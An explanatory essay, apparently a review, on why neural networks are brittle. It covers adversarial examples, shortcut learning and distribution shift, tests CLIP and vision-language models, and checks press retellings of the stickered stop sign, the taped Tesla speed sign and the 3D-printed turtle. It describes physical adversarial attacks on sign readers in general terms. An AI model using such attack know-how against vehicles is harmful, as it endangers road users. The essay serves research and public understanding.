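Accounts from 2025 and 2026 propose a cause inside the network. A layer often represents more features than it has units, so features have to share units, which is called superposition. Activating one feature then slightly activates others, and an attacker can add up many of these side effects to change the answer.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, tested this on an artificial task where they could control how features shared the network's units. When the network's middle layer had one unit per class, all 1,000 attacks failed. When the layer was narrower, attacks succeeded, and their directions closely matched those the team had calculated from how the features overlapped. The share of attacks that also worked on a separately trained network ranged from 5% to 98%. It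 was highest when correlations in the training data forced the networks to arrange their features in the same way.

The evidence from image classifiers is more mixed. In a ten-class network with a two-unit bottleneck, the overlap between classes predicted the pattern of an attack with a correlation of 0.89, but the network classified only 58.7% of clean images correctly. With ten units, accuracy rose to 89.3% and the correlation fell to 0.16. Strongly penalizing large weights during training raised the correlation back to 0.79 without a bottleneck, so the effect isn't confined to unusual designs. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but do not claim it is necessary.

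Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, go further and suggest that it may be the primary cause. In their small artificial networks, more sharing generally meant more vulnerability, and training on adversarial examples reduced the sharing. They could not adjust the sharing in a real image classifier, so there they showed only that adversarial training reduced it, and only through an indirect measure. The claim that sharing is the primary cause therefore remains unproven for the networks people use. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, also treats it as a proposal.

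Gorton and Lewis can also explain the mislabelling experiment, so it does not decide between the account from Ilyas and colleagues and the newer ones. On Gorton and Lewis's view, the altered pictures teach a network something about cats because the alterations activate combinations of useful features that happen to overlap. The explanations can also all be true, since near-linearity would let tiny changes add up, while the useful patterns and the overlaps would determine which changes work. None of them yet accounts for every adversarial example.

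### Are people immune?

These images are persuasive largely because we believe people would never fall for them. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) tested that belief with 38 people in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*. They altered photographs to fool ten networks at once, after adding a layer to each network that blurs the image roughly as the eye does. People saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a burst of patterns to interrupt further processing, and chose between two answers, such as cat or dog. The changes were fairly large, at 32 of 255 brightness levels.

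People made more mistakes on altered pictures than on clean ones. The alterations may just have made the pictures harder to see, so as a control, the team turned each alteration upside down before adding it. The flipped version is equally strong but hardly affects networks. Of 35 people judging cats and dogs, 22 did worse with the real alteration than with the flipped one. In another condition, neither available answer was right. The picture might show an aeroplane altered towards "dog", for example. People chose the targeted animal more often than they would have by chance.

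MIT Technology Review's *human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018) gave the example of a cat that had come to look like a dog. That description fits a picture in the supplement to Elsayed and colleagues' paper, but they did not use the picture in their experiment. They picked it because the cat already looked rather like a dog, and they noted that their typical images did not fool people who had time to look.

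In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) removed the time limit and used much smaller changes. They showed people two nearly identical versions of one photograph, for example an omelette, one altered towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and asked which looked more like a cat. With changes of only 2 levels in 255, people chose the version altered towards the class named in the question on 52% of trials, compared with 50% for guessing. The answers of a network not used to make the pictures matched the alteration on 85.3% of trials.

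The difference from 50% was small but reliable in that experiment, which had 389 participants, and the bias grew with the size of the change. So people are not completely insensitive to these patterns. Google DeepMind (2024), whose researchers worked on the study, presented the result as a similarity between human and machine vision, but the difference between the two is at least as striking. Although the altered omelette made people lean very slightly towards "cat" when they had to choose, people in a separate test made few errors when naming what such pictures showed, even with changes of 16 levels.

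Other studies disagree about how much people share with networks. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) asked people to guess which label a machine had given to various odd or altered images, and they often guessed correctly. Dujmović and colleagues replied in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* that this agreement depended on which images and answers the experimenters offered. When they controlled for these choices, agreement fell to near chance. Guessing a machine's label is also different from being fooled, so Veerabadran and colleagues' design, which asked people for their own judgement, is the better test of immunity.

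The comparison favours people in one respect, because an attacker can compute a network's gradient exactly but nobody can do that for a brain. The human studies used images designed against networks and tested whether they also affected people. Elsayed and colleagues noted two possible reasons why people with enough time resist these images. Human vision may be more robust, perhaps because it has many feedback connections that the tested networks lack, or people may be vulnerable to other images that nobody knows how to make. The closest thing to a direct attack is an experiment by Yuan and colleagues, which Veerabadran and colleagues describe. Yuan's team fitted a network to the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques and used it to alter pictures. The altered pictures shifted the judgements of both monkeys and people, but the changes were easy to see.

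### What this says about understanding

Goodfellow and colleagues compared classifiers to a Potemkin village, a convincing front with nothing behind it, and concluded that a good test score does not show that a model truly understands its task. That conclusion holds, because a network that switches from "panda" to near certainty about "gibbon" after an invisible change has not learned what people mean by either word. Salvatore and colleagues found much the same in CLIP, a network trained to match images with text. They could adjust noise until it matched "a photo of a bedroom" far better than real photographs usually match their descriptions. The set of images that matched the text this well was just as vast for a meaningless string of letters as for the bedroom.

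The Potemkin village comparison goes too far, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that the faint patterns also work on new photographs, so the network has learned a real regularity in its data. The weakness is also not unique to deep learning. Classifiers with no hidden layers have it too, and Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out that a deep network can, at least in principle, represent a function that resists attack.

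The results also suggest a way to interpret Marcus's claim that networks fail outside their training space, where "outside" cannot simply mean far away. According to Stevinson and colleagues, attacks activate features in combinations that natural images never produce. If so, Marcus could keep his claim, but he would have to define "outside" by the direction of a change instead of its size, and checking the claim would require looking inside the network.

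It is a separate question whether the faint patterns are worth learning. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) asks whether they are real aspects of the world that human eyes are too coarse to pick up, or artefacts. In Vedaldi's mammogram, a pattern that no doctor can see might be an early sign of cancer or a trace left by one hospital's scanner. Both could predict the diagnosis in that hospital's records, and an attacker could exploit either. Telling them apart would require testing the network on mammograms from a different scanner.

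## Do networks fail on ordinary changes that nobody designed?

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) ran a version of that scanner test on chest X-rays. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained networks at some hospitals and tested them at others. The images differed only in the way one hospital's patients and equipment differ from another's. Any difference between the training examples and the inputs met in use is called distribution shift, and it can arise without an attacker. Most of what Pontin and Marcus complained about was of this kind, such as a Breakout paddle at a new height.

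### The hospital in the X-ray

The 158,323 X-rays came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The score was the chance that a neural network ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it, so guessing would score 0.5. A neural network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana.

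Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but only 1.2% of the NIH ones, so the hospital was a strong predictor of pneumonia. Zech's team ranked the X-rays by hospital, without using the images, and got an AUC of 0.861. Another network, trained to identify the hospital from the image, was right more than 99.9% of the time for both hospitals.

That shows only that a network could use the hospital as a cue. To find out whether the pneumonia network did, the team assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia always at 5% overall. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network did about as well on X-rays from Indiana as on those from the training hospitals. When one hospital had about ten times the other's rate, the network scored higher at the training hospitals but not in Indiana. This is stronger evidence than the original drop, because the team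 had changed little except how useful the hospital was as a cue.

Networks trained at a single hospital showed no significant loss of performance in Indiana, but Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, too few to rule out a moderate loss. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* later found a larger effect, with networks losing half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Training on images from a single region, which the researchers had expected to help, did not prevent the loss.

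### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but not in general. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argued that many of deep learning's failures share one cause, reliance on shortcuts. As a small example, they trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars were always at the top right or bottom left and moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures arranged the same way but did no better than chance when the positions no longer matched.

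At least three rules fit those training pictures: classify by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A person would choose shape, but nothing in the data favours it. A held-out test with the same arrangement wouldn't distinguish the rules either, as with Pomerleau's driving network and its grassy roads. The same explanation fits classifiers that miss a cow on a beach, and the much-quoted one said to tell wolves from huskies by the snow.

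A network's design, as well as its data, affects what it learns. The star-and-moon network connected every pixel to every unit in the next layer. A convolutional network, which applies the same weights everywhere in the picture, could not have learned the position rule.

Animals and people also use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe laboratory rats that seemed to navigate a maze by subtle colour differences, but the experimenters found, after controlling for the smell of the paint, that the rats had been relying on smell. Students who memorise a chapter the night before an exam do something similar. People also recognise objects faster in their usual surroundings, but removing those surroundings impairs their recognition much less than it does a network's.

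### Elephant skin on a cat

Shortcuts can also be in the object itself, such as its texture. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) made 1,280 pictures in which an object had the texture of something else, such as a cat with elephant skin. They showed each picture to people for 300 milliseconds and gave the same pictures to four networks, with 16 possible answers. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, and 42.9% for AlexNet.

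An experiment at UCLA, reported by Stuart Wolpert, supports the same conclusion. When objects were shown with the surfaces of other objects, the first guess of a network called VGG-19 was right for only 5 of 40. It identified a teapot with a golf ball's surface as a golf ball. One of the psychologists, Philip Kellman, concluded that recognition by overall shape "doesn't seem to be in these deep learning systems at all". That claim is too strong, because in his own team's tests with solid black silhouettes, which have no surface texture, the networks had the right label among their top five guesses about half the time.

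The preference for texture also depended on the training pictures. Geirhos's team repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The new network chose shape 81% of the time. It had not trained on any of the distortions the team tested, such as added noise and altered contrast, but it handled all of them except blur better than the ordinary version did.

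Training on the repainted photographs helped networks handle kinds of damage the photographs did not contain, which counts against Marcus's position on broader training data.

Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) got the opposite result in a second experiment, *Strike (with) a Pose*. They rendered detailed 3D models of 30 objects found in traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, from many angles. The classifier Inception-v3 labelled 83% of the ordinary views correctly, but when the objects were in random positions and orientations, its median accuracy per object was 3.09%. Turning an object by as little as 8 to 10 degrees could cause an error. Adding the misclassified poses to the training data did not make the network much better at recognising other objects of the same classes, which is what Marcus would have expected.

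The 3% comes from random poses, including buses that are upside down, far away or nearly touching the camera, so it doesn't measure how often networks err on real roads. But buses do sometimes overturn, and a person would still recognize one.

### How hard was the test?

A fall in accuracy can also mean that the new test is harder for everyone. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) ran into this problem in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, when they built a new ImageNet test and tried to follow the original method exactly. They took photographs from the same website and period and asked paid workers the same questions. Accuracy on the 10,000 new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. The best network's accuracy fell from 83% to 72%.

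The newest networks lost slightly less accuracy than older ones, and the ranking hardly changed. If ten years of competition had tuned networks to the old test, the newest should have lost the most. Recht and colleagues instead attributed the drop to small differences in how workers had selected the images. When they kept only the photographs that workers had most often judged to match the label, accuracy was about 2 points higher than on the original test.

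Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found a flaw in how Recht's team had matched the new images to the old ones. The team had tried to make both sets equally easy to recognise, judging ease by the share of workers who accepted each image. With only about ten workers per image, that share is partly luck. Engstrom and colleagues compare the problem to matching a pile of fair coins to a pile of two-headed ones. If every coin is flipped ten times, some fair coins will come up heads every time and look like a match, but flipping them again would expose them. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 new workers, the acceptance rate was 85.2% for the old images and 80.7% for the new. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy unexplained. The best-known evidence that networks fail on practically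 identical photographs was therefore mostly a result of the new images being harder to recognise.

Other drops are too large for that explanation. For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs that are clear to people but not to networks. They started, for example, with 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, discarded those that two ResNet-50 classifiers came close to getting right, and chose 80 of the rest by hand. DenseNet-121, a network they had not used for the selection, scored about 2% on the set. They put human accuracy at about 90%. *Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool* reported some of the mistakes, including a dragonfly labelled as a manhole cover.

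The filter removed 89% of the dragonfly images and left the worst cases from a large set, so the 2% does not represent how networks perform on everyday images. The result does show that different networks fail on the same images, and that people do not.

Photographs degraded by bad weather or poor cameras are more common than freak ones. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) damaged the ImageNet validation photographs in 15 ways, including snow, fog, blur and heavy compression, each at five strengths. ResNet-50 made about 77% as many errors on the damaged photographs as AlexNet, but it also made far fewer errors on clean ones. The amount of accuracy that networks lost when the damage was added had barely improved since 2012.

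### Did broader training fix it?

Chollet told Nature in 2019 that there were "no fixes for the fundamental brittleness of deep neural networks". Less than two years later, the strongest evidence against this claim came from OpenAI's CLIP, a network trained on 400 million pictures from the internet and the text that accompanied them. CLIP classifies a photograph by comparing it with phrases such as "a photo of a dog" and picking the closest, so it needs no ImageNet training. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reported that this approach narrowed the gap between accuracy on ImageNet and accuracy on shifted versions of it by up to 75%. On ImageNet-A, CLIP scored 77.1%, against 2.7% for an ordinary classifier that was equally accurate on ImageNet. *Caption supervision enables robust learners* (2022) calls CLIP the first model of its kind with robustness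 comparable to people's across a wide range of such shifts.

OpenAI's own paper, however, reported that CLIP read only 88% of handwritten digits correctly, worse than a simple classifier working on raw pixels. A search found almost no similar pictures in its training data. The paper concluded that CLIP "tries to circumvent the problem" by training on so much data that nothing it meets is new. On this account, Marcus was right about networks, and OpenAI had only enlarged the training space.

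That account may be incomplete, depending on what CLIP had trained on. Copies of test images in the training data explain little of CLIP's robustness. OpenAI looked for near-duplicates and found a median overlap of 2.2% across 35 test sets, which raised accuracy by at most 0.6 points. Learning from sentences instead of labels does not explain the robustness either. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) found that with the same training images, CLIP-style networks were no more robust than ordinary classifiers. The remaining explanation is the range of images CLIP trained on.

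Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, tested whether CLIP does well on shifted tests because its training data contains similar images. One of these tests consists of sketches of ImageNet objects. CLIP's public training data contained many similar sketches, and its accuracy was 69% on sketches with a duplicate in that data but 35% on those with nothing close. The team deleted every training picture that resembled a test image more closely than any ImageNet photograph did, then retrained CLIP. Performance fell only slightly, so it did not depend mainly on near-copies of the test images.

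But the deletion left many other drawings in the training data. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) trained CLIP on 57 million natural photographs, with no drawings or paintings. The model then did much worse on drawings and other renditions. Together, the two experiments suggest that CLIP can recognise a new sketch of a dog if it has trained on sketches of other things, but has much more trouble if it has never trained on sketches. That would be more than memorisation, but less generalisation than the 75% figure seemed to show. How people would do under the same conditions is also unclear, because almost every adult has seen drawings.

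### Current vision-language models

Today's chatbots that accept pictures usually join an image network to a language model. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 such models, all with downloadable weights, on 133 kinds and strengths of image damage. The nine models in the main comparison scored between 85% and 91% on a general test of questions about clean images. Most mild damage lowered their scores by a point or less. Even severe darkening lowered them by only 1.6 points on average, and a network from 2018 would probably have done worse.

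How bad a picture looks to a person is a poor guide to how much it will harm a network's performance, so a developer cannot find the weak spots by eye. Mild "glass blur", which shuffles pixels slightly as frosted glass does, lowered scores by 8 points. Turning the picture upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe kinds of damage. The worst changes, which resampled or warped the image, lowered scores by up to 34 points. Larger models were not reliably more robust.

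These were fairly small open models, so the leading commercial systems may do better. The study also shows why clean scores mislead. With the picture removed, one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B, still answered 42% of the questions correctly from the wording and choices alone.

Training a network to resist attacks does not necessarily help it handle ordinary changes. Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* that versions of CLIP hardened against deliberate pixel changes could be more vulnerable to naturally hard images than the original. In 2019, Recht's team had found that a network trained to resist attacks gained no advantage on their rebuilt test of small photographs.

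### Changes of wording

For a language model, the equivalent of a snowy photograph is a reworded question. Developers have less evidence than they should about the effects of rewording because, as *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) points out, benchmarks for models that take both pictures and text rarely vary the wording systematically.

Some of the better tests come from medicine. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), Gu and colleagues at Microsoft stress-tested six leading models, including GPT-5, on six medical benchmarks. Models often chose the right answer even after the researchers had removed the image a question was about, and trivial changes to the prompt could change an answer. Answering correctly without the image is a shortcut in the strict sense. The questions are partly at fault, since a well-informed doctor could also guess some of the answers without the scan, but a high score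 is still weak evidence that a model can read scans.

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina and colleagues (2025) tested more everyday changes by adding typing errors, extra spaces, or anxious and uncertain phrasing to patients' messages without changing the clinical facts. Four language models became roughly 7 to 9% more likely to tell the patient to manage the problem at home. Neither study covers the models of late 2026, and the size of the effect may well have changed. Critics have made similar use of altered arithmetic problems, which raise the further question of whether a model reasons at all.

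### Driverless cars

In 2018 the computer scientist Pedro Domingos predicted that a self-driving car would eventually meet something it had no experience of, even after millions of miles. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, has since driven enough miles to test that prediction.

Waymo's average record is very good. A paper by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo staff, covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver up to January 2025. It found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would be expected to have over the same distance in the same cities, and 92% fewer that injured pedestrians. Waymo's figures to September 2025, for 127 million miles, show about 90% fewer serious crashes. The company chose the method, and human crash rates are partly estimates because people don't report every collision, but errors of that sort are unlikely to account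 for a difference this large. The cars also rely on laser sensors, detailed maps, hand-written software and remote staff, so their record isn't a pure test of deep networks.

The failures are harder to reconcile with that average. In the autumn of 2025 the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo cars had illegally passed stopped school buses 19 times. Some of these incidents came after Waymo had updated its software to fix the problem, and in December it issued a recall, which was another software update. No child was hurt. A stopped school bus is an everyday sight covered by an explicit rule, so lack of experience is not an obvious explanation, and the case is not quite what Domingos had in mind.

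The power cut that hit San Francisco on 20 December 2025 fits his prediction better. With traffic lights dark across much of the city, Waymo cars stopped at junctions and blocked traffic, and the company suspended its service. The cars could handle a dark signal by treating it as a four-way stop, and Waymo said they had passed through more than 7,000 of them that day. But the system had no experience of a whole district of dark signals. The cars sometimes requested confirmation from remote staff, and the outage produced so many requests at once that the answers came too slowly.

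Waymo's cars run the same software, so a situation that one car can't handle, such as a dark junction, can make hundreds fail on the same evening, whereas a confused human driver holds up only one junction. A crash rate averaged over millions of ordinary miles is of little use in predicting such failures.

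## Do the press's best-known examples show what they are said to show?

Waymo's failures in Austin and San Francisco happened on public roads, but most of the stories that gave deep networks a reputation for being brittle or opaque began in laboratories, including the most famous one, about a stop sign. Several of these stories changed as writers repeated them.

### The stickered stop sign

*Why deep-learning AIs are so easy to fool* opens with a self-driving car that accelerates into a busy junction because someone has stuck four small rectangles on a stop sign. The article acknowledges in the next paragraph that this has never happened. Other writers wrongly reported that stickers had fooled a real car. According to MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* (2020), the Berkeley professor Dawn Song had used stickers to make a self-driving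 car mistake a stop sign for a 45-mph speed limit sign. *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, a story archived by News Sniffer, says the car was a Tesla. Researchers made the same mistake in a technical review, *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), which states that the sign can confuse "an autonomous vehicle from any distance and viewpoint".

*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) used two road-sign classifiers that the team had built itself, and did not involve an autonomous vehicle. The main classifier had three convolutional layers, covered 17 American signs and got 91% of its test images right. The team, which included Song, had full access to this classifier's weights and used them to make black and white stickers, designed to pass for graffiti and to work from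 different distances and angles.

The researchers put the stickers on a real stop sign and photographed it from 15 positions, up to 40 feet away. The network classified it as a "speed limit 45" sign every time. They then filmed the sign with a smartphone while driving towards it at up to 20 miles an hour, and the network made the same mistake in 84.8% of the frames they sampled.

Before each test, someone had cropped the image to the sign by hand. With rougher crops, the network classified the sign as "speed limit 45" about 70% of the time, though it still misclassified it 90% of the time. Its confidence was also often low. From one position, it gave "speed limit 45" a probability of 37% and "stop" 31%.

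Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) at the University of Illinois objected mainly to the cropping in their reply, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. A classifier names whatever fills the picture, but a car needs a detector, which has to find the sign in a whole street scene and draw a box around it, usually slightly out of place. The Illinois team ran two widely used detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's videos, and both found the doctored signs about as well as ordinary ones.

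The Illinois group had already argued that such attacks would fail at a distance. In *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, they photographed small printed stop signs. With one attack, YOLO detected the altered signs 45% as often as clean ones from half a metre away and 96% as often from a metre and a half. This was weak evidence for their argument, because YOLO detected only 28% of the clean signs at the longer distance. Another attack worked better from further away.

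Their criticism of the sticker experiment was sound. They also made the wider claim that there was no evidence anyone could make an object that fools a detector, which held for about two months. In December 2017 three of the four published *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. They fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including with physical objects, but only by making large changes. Eykholt and colleagues reported that an improved version of their own method also worked on YOLO.

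### Attacks on cars that people can buy

A sign reader in a production car is harder to attack, because outsiders can't see its weights. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reports the first successful attack on one, using altered speed-limit signs. The security company McAfee described the better-known demonstration in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020).

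McAfee's researchers designed stickers to fool a classifier of their own, then tested them with two 2016 Teslas that had a Mobileye EyeQ3 camera. The cars displayed a 35-mph sign with the stickers on it as 85. The researchers removed stickers to see when the effect would stop, and the cars still displayed 85 when the only alteration was a two-inch strip of black tape that lengthened the middle bar of the 3.

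MIT Technology Review reported that both cars "sped up 50 miles per hour". In McAfee's account, the cruise control began accelerating towards 85 and the driver braked well before the car reached that speed. The acceleration seemed to happen only with the first version of that cruise control, when the driver double-tapped the lever. A 2020 vehicle with Mobileye's latest camera did not misread the sign, although McAfee had tested it very little. Fortune (2020) was more careful, and quoted McAfee's Steve Povolny saying that a real attack was "quite improbable" until cars were truly autonomous.

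Mobileye replied that the tape would make a person read 85 too. McAfee wrote that many people who saw the sign did not notice the change, but gave no figures for what speed they read. If they read 35, the result is in one way worse than the stop-sign story, because anyone can lengthen a 3 with tape, without any computation.

The broadest test so far is by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They took four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from best-selling brands, and tried three published attacks meant to stop a car from registering a sign at all. They designed each attack on two publicly available types of detector, hoping it would transfer to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each.

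In 28 of the 30, the attack failed every time. In the other two, both on stop signs and the same car, it worked every time. One of those two used Eykholt and colleagues' method. The overall success rate was 6.7%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks transferred to other systems.

Wang and colleagues think one reason may be that cars keep signs in memory. After seeing a sign for one second, three of the four cars still had it in memory a minute after the team hid it, and cleared it only after driving past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attacker has to succeed throughout the approach. But memory makes it easier to get the car to register a fake sign, because the attacker has to succeed only once. Memory also can't explain all the results, since the car without it resisted every attack and two attacks fooled one of the cars that had it.

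The team drove at 5 miles an hour, in sunshine, on the roof of a car park, and had to rebuild the attacks from the published descriptions because nobody had released the code. An attacker with a copy of a car's software might do much better. The evidence is that attackers without one can now make stickers that can reliably fool a particular car but usually fail on others.

### The turtle and the striped school bus

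Early adversarial images were easily undone. A network classified one doctored photograph of a cat as guacamole, but classified it as a cat again when the photograph was turned sideways. Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* describes how Anish Athalye and other students at MIT overcame this problem and made a network classify a turtle as a rifle. They searched for a surface pattern that would work across many simulated views, then 3D-printed the object with that pattern. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that a standard ImageNet classifier put such objects in the wrong class the students had chosen, from a variety of angles and in different lighting. A later review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), says that the classifier labelled the turtle a rifle in most cases.

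The turtle is good evidence against the Illinois group's early hope that a moving camera would be enough protection. It is much weaker evidence that security equipment can be fooled. Athalye speculated that an attack might disguise a bomb in an airport X-ray, but the turtle's pattern is made of surface colours, which X-rays do not record. Mistaking a turtle for a rifle would also cause a false alarm rather than let a weapon through, although an attacker could in principle aim for the opposite mistake. Eykholt and colleagues pointed out that the MIT students had printed small replicas, whereas their own stickers went on a full-sized sign already in use.

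The striped school bus comes from the 2014 study by Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune. They generated patterns and kept those that a network assigned to some class with high confidence, rather than disguising one object as another. Scientific American reported that a network might classify wiggly lines as a starfish or black and yellow stripes as a school bus.

"School bus" is an understandable label for a black and yellow pattern when the system cannot answer "none of these", since few of its 1,000 labels are for black and yellow things. The fault is its high confidence. A pattern can contain more of what raises the "school bus" score than any photograph of a bus does, and softmax then turns the high score into near certainty.

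The experiment shows that stripes are enough to produce the label, but not that a network uses nothing else when it classifies a photograph of a real bus. Clune warned that hackers might steer a car into a billboard this way, but his team had not tested that scenario.

### The wolf in the snow and the tanks in the sun

Many writers have told the story of a network that seemed to tell wolves from huskies but had really learned to look for snow. Gwern's *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes a 2017 version in which this happened by accident and the network "learned incorrectly".

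Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained a bad classifier to test whether people would spot the problem. For a 2016 paper on the explanation software that Knight later described, they chose 20 training pictures in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. They showed ten of the classifier's answers, including a husky in snow labelled as a wolf, to 27 graduate students who had all taken a course in machine learning. Then they showed the students which parts of each picture had most influenced the answer.

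| Students' judgement | Before the explanations | After the explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The wolf example is therefore evidence that more than a third of a trained audience will trust a bad classifier after seeing its answers, and that a simple explanation can change their minds. It doesn't show how often networks learn the background by mistake. Writers who use the story to show that networks are opaque nearly reverse its result, because the explanation in the experiment worked.

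The tank story is older, and no one has found an experiment behind it. In the usual version, the US Army trains a network to spot camouflaged tanks. It does perfectly, but then someone notices that the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and those without on sunny ones. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, collected versions going back to the early 1990s and found that they differ on almost every detail. In some, the tanks were photographed in sun and the empty woods under cloud. In others, the network had to tell American tanks from Russian ones, or the photographs came from two rolls of film developed differently. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, called the story a "legend" in one text of 1992 and told it as fact in another. In October 2017 Tomaso Poggio of MIT offered it to the New York Times as a classic parable.

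Gwern traces the story to a question that the computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled asking at a conference in Los Angeles in about 1963. The speaker had described a network that could detect tanks in photographs, and Fredkin suggested that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. He did not say that anyone had checked whether this was true. Gwern thinks the talk was probably about work by Laveen Kanal and Neal Randall, whose group's processing of its aerial photographs removed overall brightness. If so, the network could hardly have relied on brightness to detect tanks. This link is a guess, but no version of the story has a better source. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of AI failures, lists the tank story as Incident 29 and includes Gwern's debunking as a report on it.

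Gwern also argues that such errors are not a very serious or common problem in practice, partly because developers now routinely vary the brightness and colour of training images. The chest X-ray studies are evidence against this. Zech and colleagues' pneumonia network relied on which hospital an image came from, and changing the brightness would not have removed that cue.

### The Humvee and the hospital

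Dean Pomerleau's Humvee did swerve, by his own account, and the network had been relying on the grass at the roadside. The failure is less mysterious than it sounds, because Pomerleau trained the network for only a few minutes on each trip, so it had very little chance to learn what a road looks like without grass. The network was also, in his words, "a poor man's version" of the networks of 2016. The article that made the story famous used it to introduce the black-box problem, but Pomerleau found the cause by giving the network different images and recording how it responded. He could do this because he had the network, the time and an idea of what to vary.

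Deep Patient is the hardest of the stories to assess, because the main claim is that Joel Dudley's team did not know how their network anticipated schizophrenia. Knight wrote about what something like it would need to provide if it were ever to help doctors, and did not say that they were using it. Bleicher, in *Demystifying The Black Box That Is Artificial Intelligence*, called it experimental. But Brandt, in *Deep Learning: The Most Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, described it as "used by the Mount Sinai Hospital" and able to diagnose deadly diseases.

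Bleicher also explained that the network predicted whether a patient would receive a particular diagnosis within the next year. That is not quite the same as predicting who will fall ill, because in the months before a diagnosis the patient's record may already contain referrals, tests and prescriptions from doctors who suspect what is wrong. A network could score well by picking up their suspicions. Knight's article neither rules this out nor shows that it happened, and Dudley's remark that "we don't know how they work" is a reason to investigate it. The remark describes only what one team knew in 2017, so it does not show that nobody could have found out.

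### How the stories changed

The stop sign and Deep Patient are the clearest cases of a research prototype that writers later described as a product. Their first readers got the right information. Fortune (2017) reported that the stickers had fooled a "demonstration neural network". Writers dropped this detail later, when they mentioned the study only as background in articles on other subjects. Writers who told the wolf story left out a more important fact, that the researchers had built the fault in.

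Retellings of the stop sign and Tesla experiments exaggerated what had happened to a car, and speculation about the turtle and the striped bus went well beyond the experiments. The classifiers were still brittle. Eykholt and colleagues' network misread the sign nearly every time, and a strip of tape changed the speed shown in a car that people were driving. The press exaggerated the danger to the public, which depends on whether an attacker can reach the system, whether the attack transfers and how the rest of the car responds to a wrong answer.

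The wolf and tank stories, by contrast, make shortcuts seem less of a problem than they are. In both, the false cue is a single feature, such as snow or sunshine, that anyone can see in the pictures. The hospital cue in Zech and colleagues' X-rays was much harder to spot, and a radiologist looking at one image would have had no reason to suspect it. The X-ray case is also real, unlike the tank story, so it gives critics a better example of a network that learned the wrong thing.

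## How far has research made networks robust?

An obvious way to stop a network from labelling an altered image of a panda as a gibbon is to add such images to the training set with the label "panda". Goodfellow and colleagues proposed this method, which became known as adversarial training, in 2014. But training changes the network's weights, and an attacker can use the new weights to compute a fresh set of altered images.

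### Training against the worst case

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the problem as a game between two players. One player chooses the most harmful change to each image, and the other chooses weights that keep the harm small:

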